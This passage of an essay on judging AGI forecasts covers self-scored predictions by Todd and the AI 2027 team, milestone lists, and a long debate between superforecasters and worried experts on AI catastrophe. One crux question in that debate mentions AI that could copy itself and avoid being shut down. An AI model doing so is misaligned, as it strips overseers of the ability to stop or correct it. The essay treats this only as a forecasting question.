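All ten come true, and Anton announces that he was right about AI, but Ruth also scored ten out of ten. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Anton by 99 to 92, or about 52% to 48%. The nine shared predictions make no difference, because both forecasters expected them.

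Suppose they had also forecast whether an AI would run a small office unaided for a month by the end of 2027, and Ruth had said 30% and Anton 5%. Starting again from equal trust, the observer should give Anton's outlook a probability of about 58% if no AI manages it and 14% if one does. The observer learns more from this one question than from the other ten because Ruth and Anton disagree about it.

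Even when someone else writes the questions, the scores may not distinguish people with short AGI timelines from people with long ones. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025, including benchmark scores, company revenues and public concern. Those who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected this later, but the difference was small and could be chance. The survey included few committed sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

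People with very different AGI timelines can agree about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, from the AI 2027 team, and Ege Erdil, an AI entrepreneur who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. If both predict a benchmark score correctly, neither has much reason to change his AGI forecast.

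### Convenient mistakes

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Nineteen months later, he scored his forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and found many of them too slow.

He scored his own forecasts, but he hadn't chosen all the questions. In August 2025 he had joined an expert panel and made what he calls rushed forecasts for it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on a difficult coding test by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Results on three other questions were still within his stated ranges, though two of those forecasts are for the end of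 2026.

Todd traces the errors to two habits. He had often forecast a pace halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. He had also treated a rise in scores from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to about 12%, when the equivalent is a doubling to 20%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

Self-scoring ought to help a forecaster find a specific error and change his method, as he did here. But he made the corrections about ten months before publishing the review, so the review can't have caused them, although checking his forecasts earlier may have. The changes also concern how he extrapolates test scores, and an AGI date depends on many other things.

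Todd's mistake was also comfortable to admit, because he could tell people who had accused him of hype that he hadn't been bold enough. Brooks found that he hadn't been sceptical enough. Both may be right about their own records, but each admitted an error that makes his general outlook look stronger.

A forecaster's own list of predictions also leaves out whatever they said elsewhere. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus had already made his predictions for the year, so the remark didn't affect his score of sixteen out of seventeen.

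Forecasters can make their lists more demanding by stating how hard each item is. In January 2026 a writer at Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, chose five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. If those figures were right, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August it had done roughly four, on a generous count. It had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the mathematics olympiad, probably produced a basic visual novel and, "in spirit", written a publishable mathematics paper, but it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding.

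One of the AI models that helped with the marking at first passed a task that required a coherent four-minute film, but when the writer asked for the best examples, they were simpler scenes such as fish swimming.

The writer concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but saw no need to raise the odds of an intelligence explosion "mechanically". One reason was that the milestone tasks had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. This is a good reason, but someone protecting an old forecast could also give it. Readers could judge it better if the writer had said in January how much each result would count, as Paul Christiano did with the olympiad medal.

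The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 itself and got a less favorable result. It estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from the project's August 2026 update and considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The predictions were hard because the scenario was much more aggressive than most forecasts. A pace score also implies a date. The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, getting there would take 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 75% it would take 44 months, until late 2028.

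This arithmetic doesn't account for the acceleration central to the scenario, and the pace depends on which predictions are averaged. For example, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Still, a score of 65% gave the team a reason to move its dates away from the one in the title of its best-known work.

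The team moved its dates later and then earlier, but Daniel Kokotajlo attributed the second change mainly to METR's measurements, so the grading was at most one of several influences.

### Eight weeks of argument

Self-scorers usually choose their own questions, but in a structured debate an opponent can help choose them. Opponents did this in the project on AI catastrophe by 2100 mentioned in the first section, which Rosenberg and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. The 11 worried participants were experts referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

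Each group's median shows how little changed, even though participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project.

| Group | Median hours | Chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 31 | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

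Both groups understood the opposing case but still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disputes came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations. One of the questions whose answer would most change the groups' views was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't.

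Reputation doesn't easily explain why the sceptics barely changed their estimates. A commenter on the project's summary pointed out that superforecasters had little to lose by raising theirs from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The commenter thought people who work on AI safety might find it harder to lower their estimates, because their work matters enormously if the danger is real.

Although the project was about risk, it included two questions about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Two AGI forecasters could therefore spend weeks arguing about a milestone they agree on if they don't first settle which one they mean.

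Debates about AGI dates may also find better test questions than the debate about extinction did. Progress in many AI abilities did little to settle the extinction argument, because someone can expect very capable AI and still think it will be safe. A forecast of AGI's date is largely about when those abilities will arrive. As in the extinction debate, though, people can probably learn an opponent's case well enough to explain it and still not accept it.

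An earlier and longer tournament on threats to humanity had much the same outcome. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither group changed the other's views much.

Scientists who run experiments with their opponents seem only a little more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports survey responses from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. Some beliefs had shifted, but none of the scholars said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved enough. One person who had refereed several of these projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but didn't think the results had called for it. Almost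 all the scholars would join another such project, although nobody whose project had collapsed replied to the survey.

To show whether debate itself makes revision easier or harder, a study would need a comparison group that reads the same material for the same number of hours without debating an opponent.

### An invitation to admit error

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, in which Rohrer and colleagues invited other psychologists to follow her example. Contributors got a publication if they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own papers and accepted responsibility for the mistake.

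The organisers weren't sure that anyone would reply. They received statements about six studies in the first round and seven more after they posted a draft of their article. Two of the 13 came from the organisers themselves, including one from Tal Yarkoni, who wrote that most of the conclusions in his 2005 paper were "absurd on their face".

Many more people could have come forward. In the project's anonymous survey of 316 scientists, about 12% (some 38 people) described a case that would have met the project's strict conditions. Not all of them were psychologists, and some may never have heard of the project, but the organisers suspect that people also find it easier to admire an admission of error than to make one.

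Uncertainty kept more scientists from disclosing a loss of confidence than worry about how it would look. A quarter of those who kept quiet said they had no suitable place to publish it, and a quarter said they didn't know how best to explain it. An invitation with a set format solves both problems. It doesn't make anyone more certain, but that matters less for forecasters, who can move a date by a year without being certain that the old one is wrong.

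Corrections also have to reach people who still rely on the original claim. In 2013 two of the project's contributors published a finding that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers. They helped overturn it in 2014, but a German weekly repeated it in January 2018. The journalist published a correction within a month of hearing about the mistake. Rohrer and colleagues therefore want corrections linked closely to the original article. A forecaster can easily do this for an old web page, as the AI Futures Project did when it added a note to AI 2027, but not for a printed book.

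### What could a forecaster adopt?

Holding people accountable for their method has the best experimental support of the practices that might help. Frequent small updates are associated with accuracy but mostly don't cause it. The Loss-of-Confidence Project shows that inviting people to admit lost confidence can prompt admissions, though it can't show how many of the 13 would have appeared anyway. The evidence supports using debate to find out where people disagree, but gives little reason to expect them to converge.

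No experiment has shown that an annual scorecard makes anyone revise an AGI date. Keeping one is still sensible, especially if someone else writes some of the questions and scores the answers. The forecaster should assign a probability to each possible answer and say beforehand how far that answer would move her AGI date.

Ruth could ask Anton to write five of her ten questions every January. He would ask about things she expects and he doesn't, which her own list is most likely to leave out. He'd have no reason to be as hard on himself, so she should write five of his questions.
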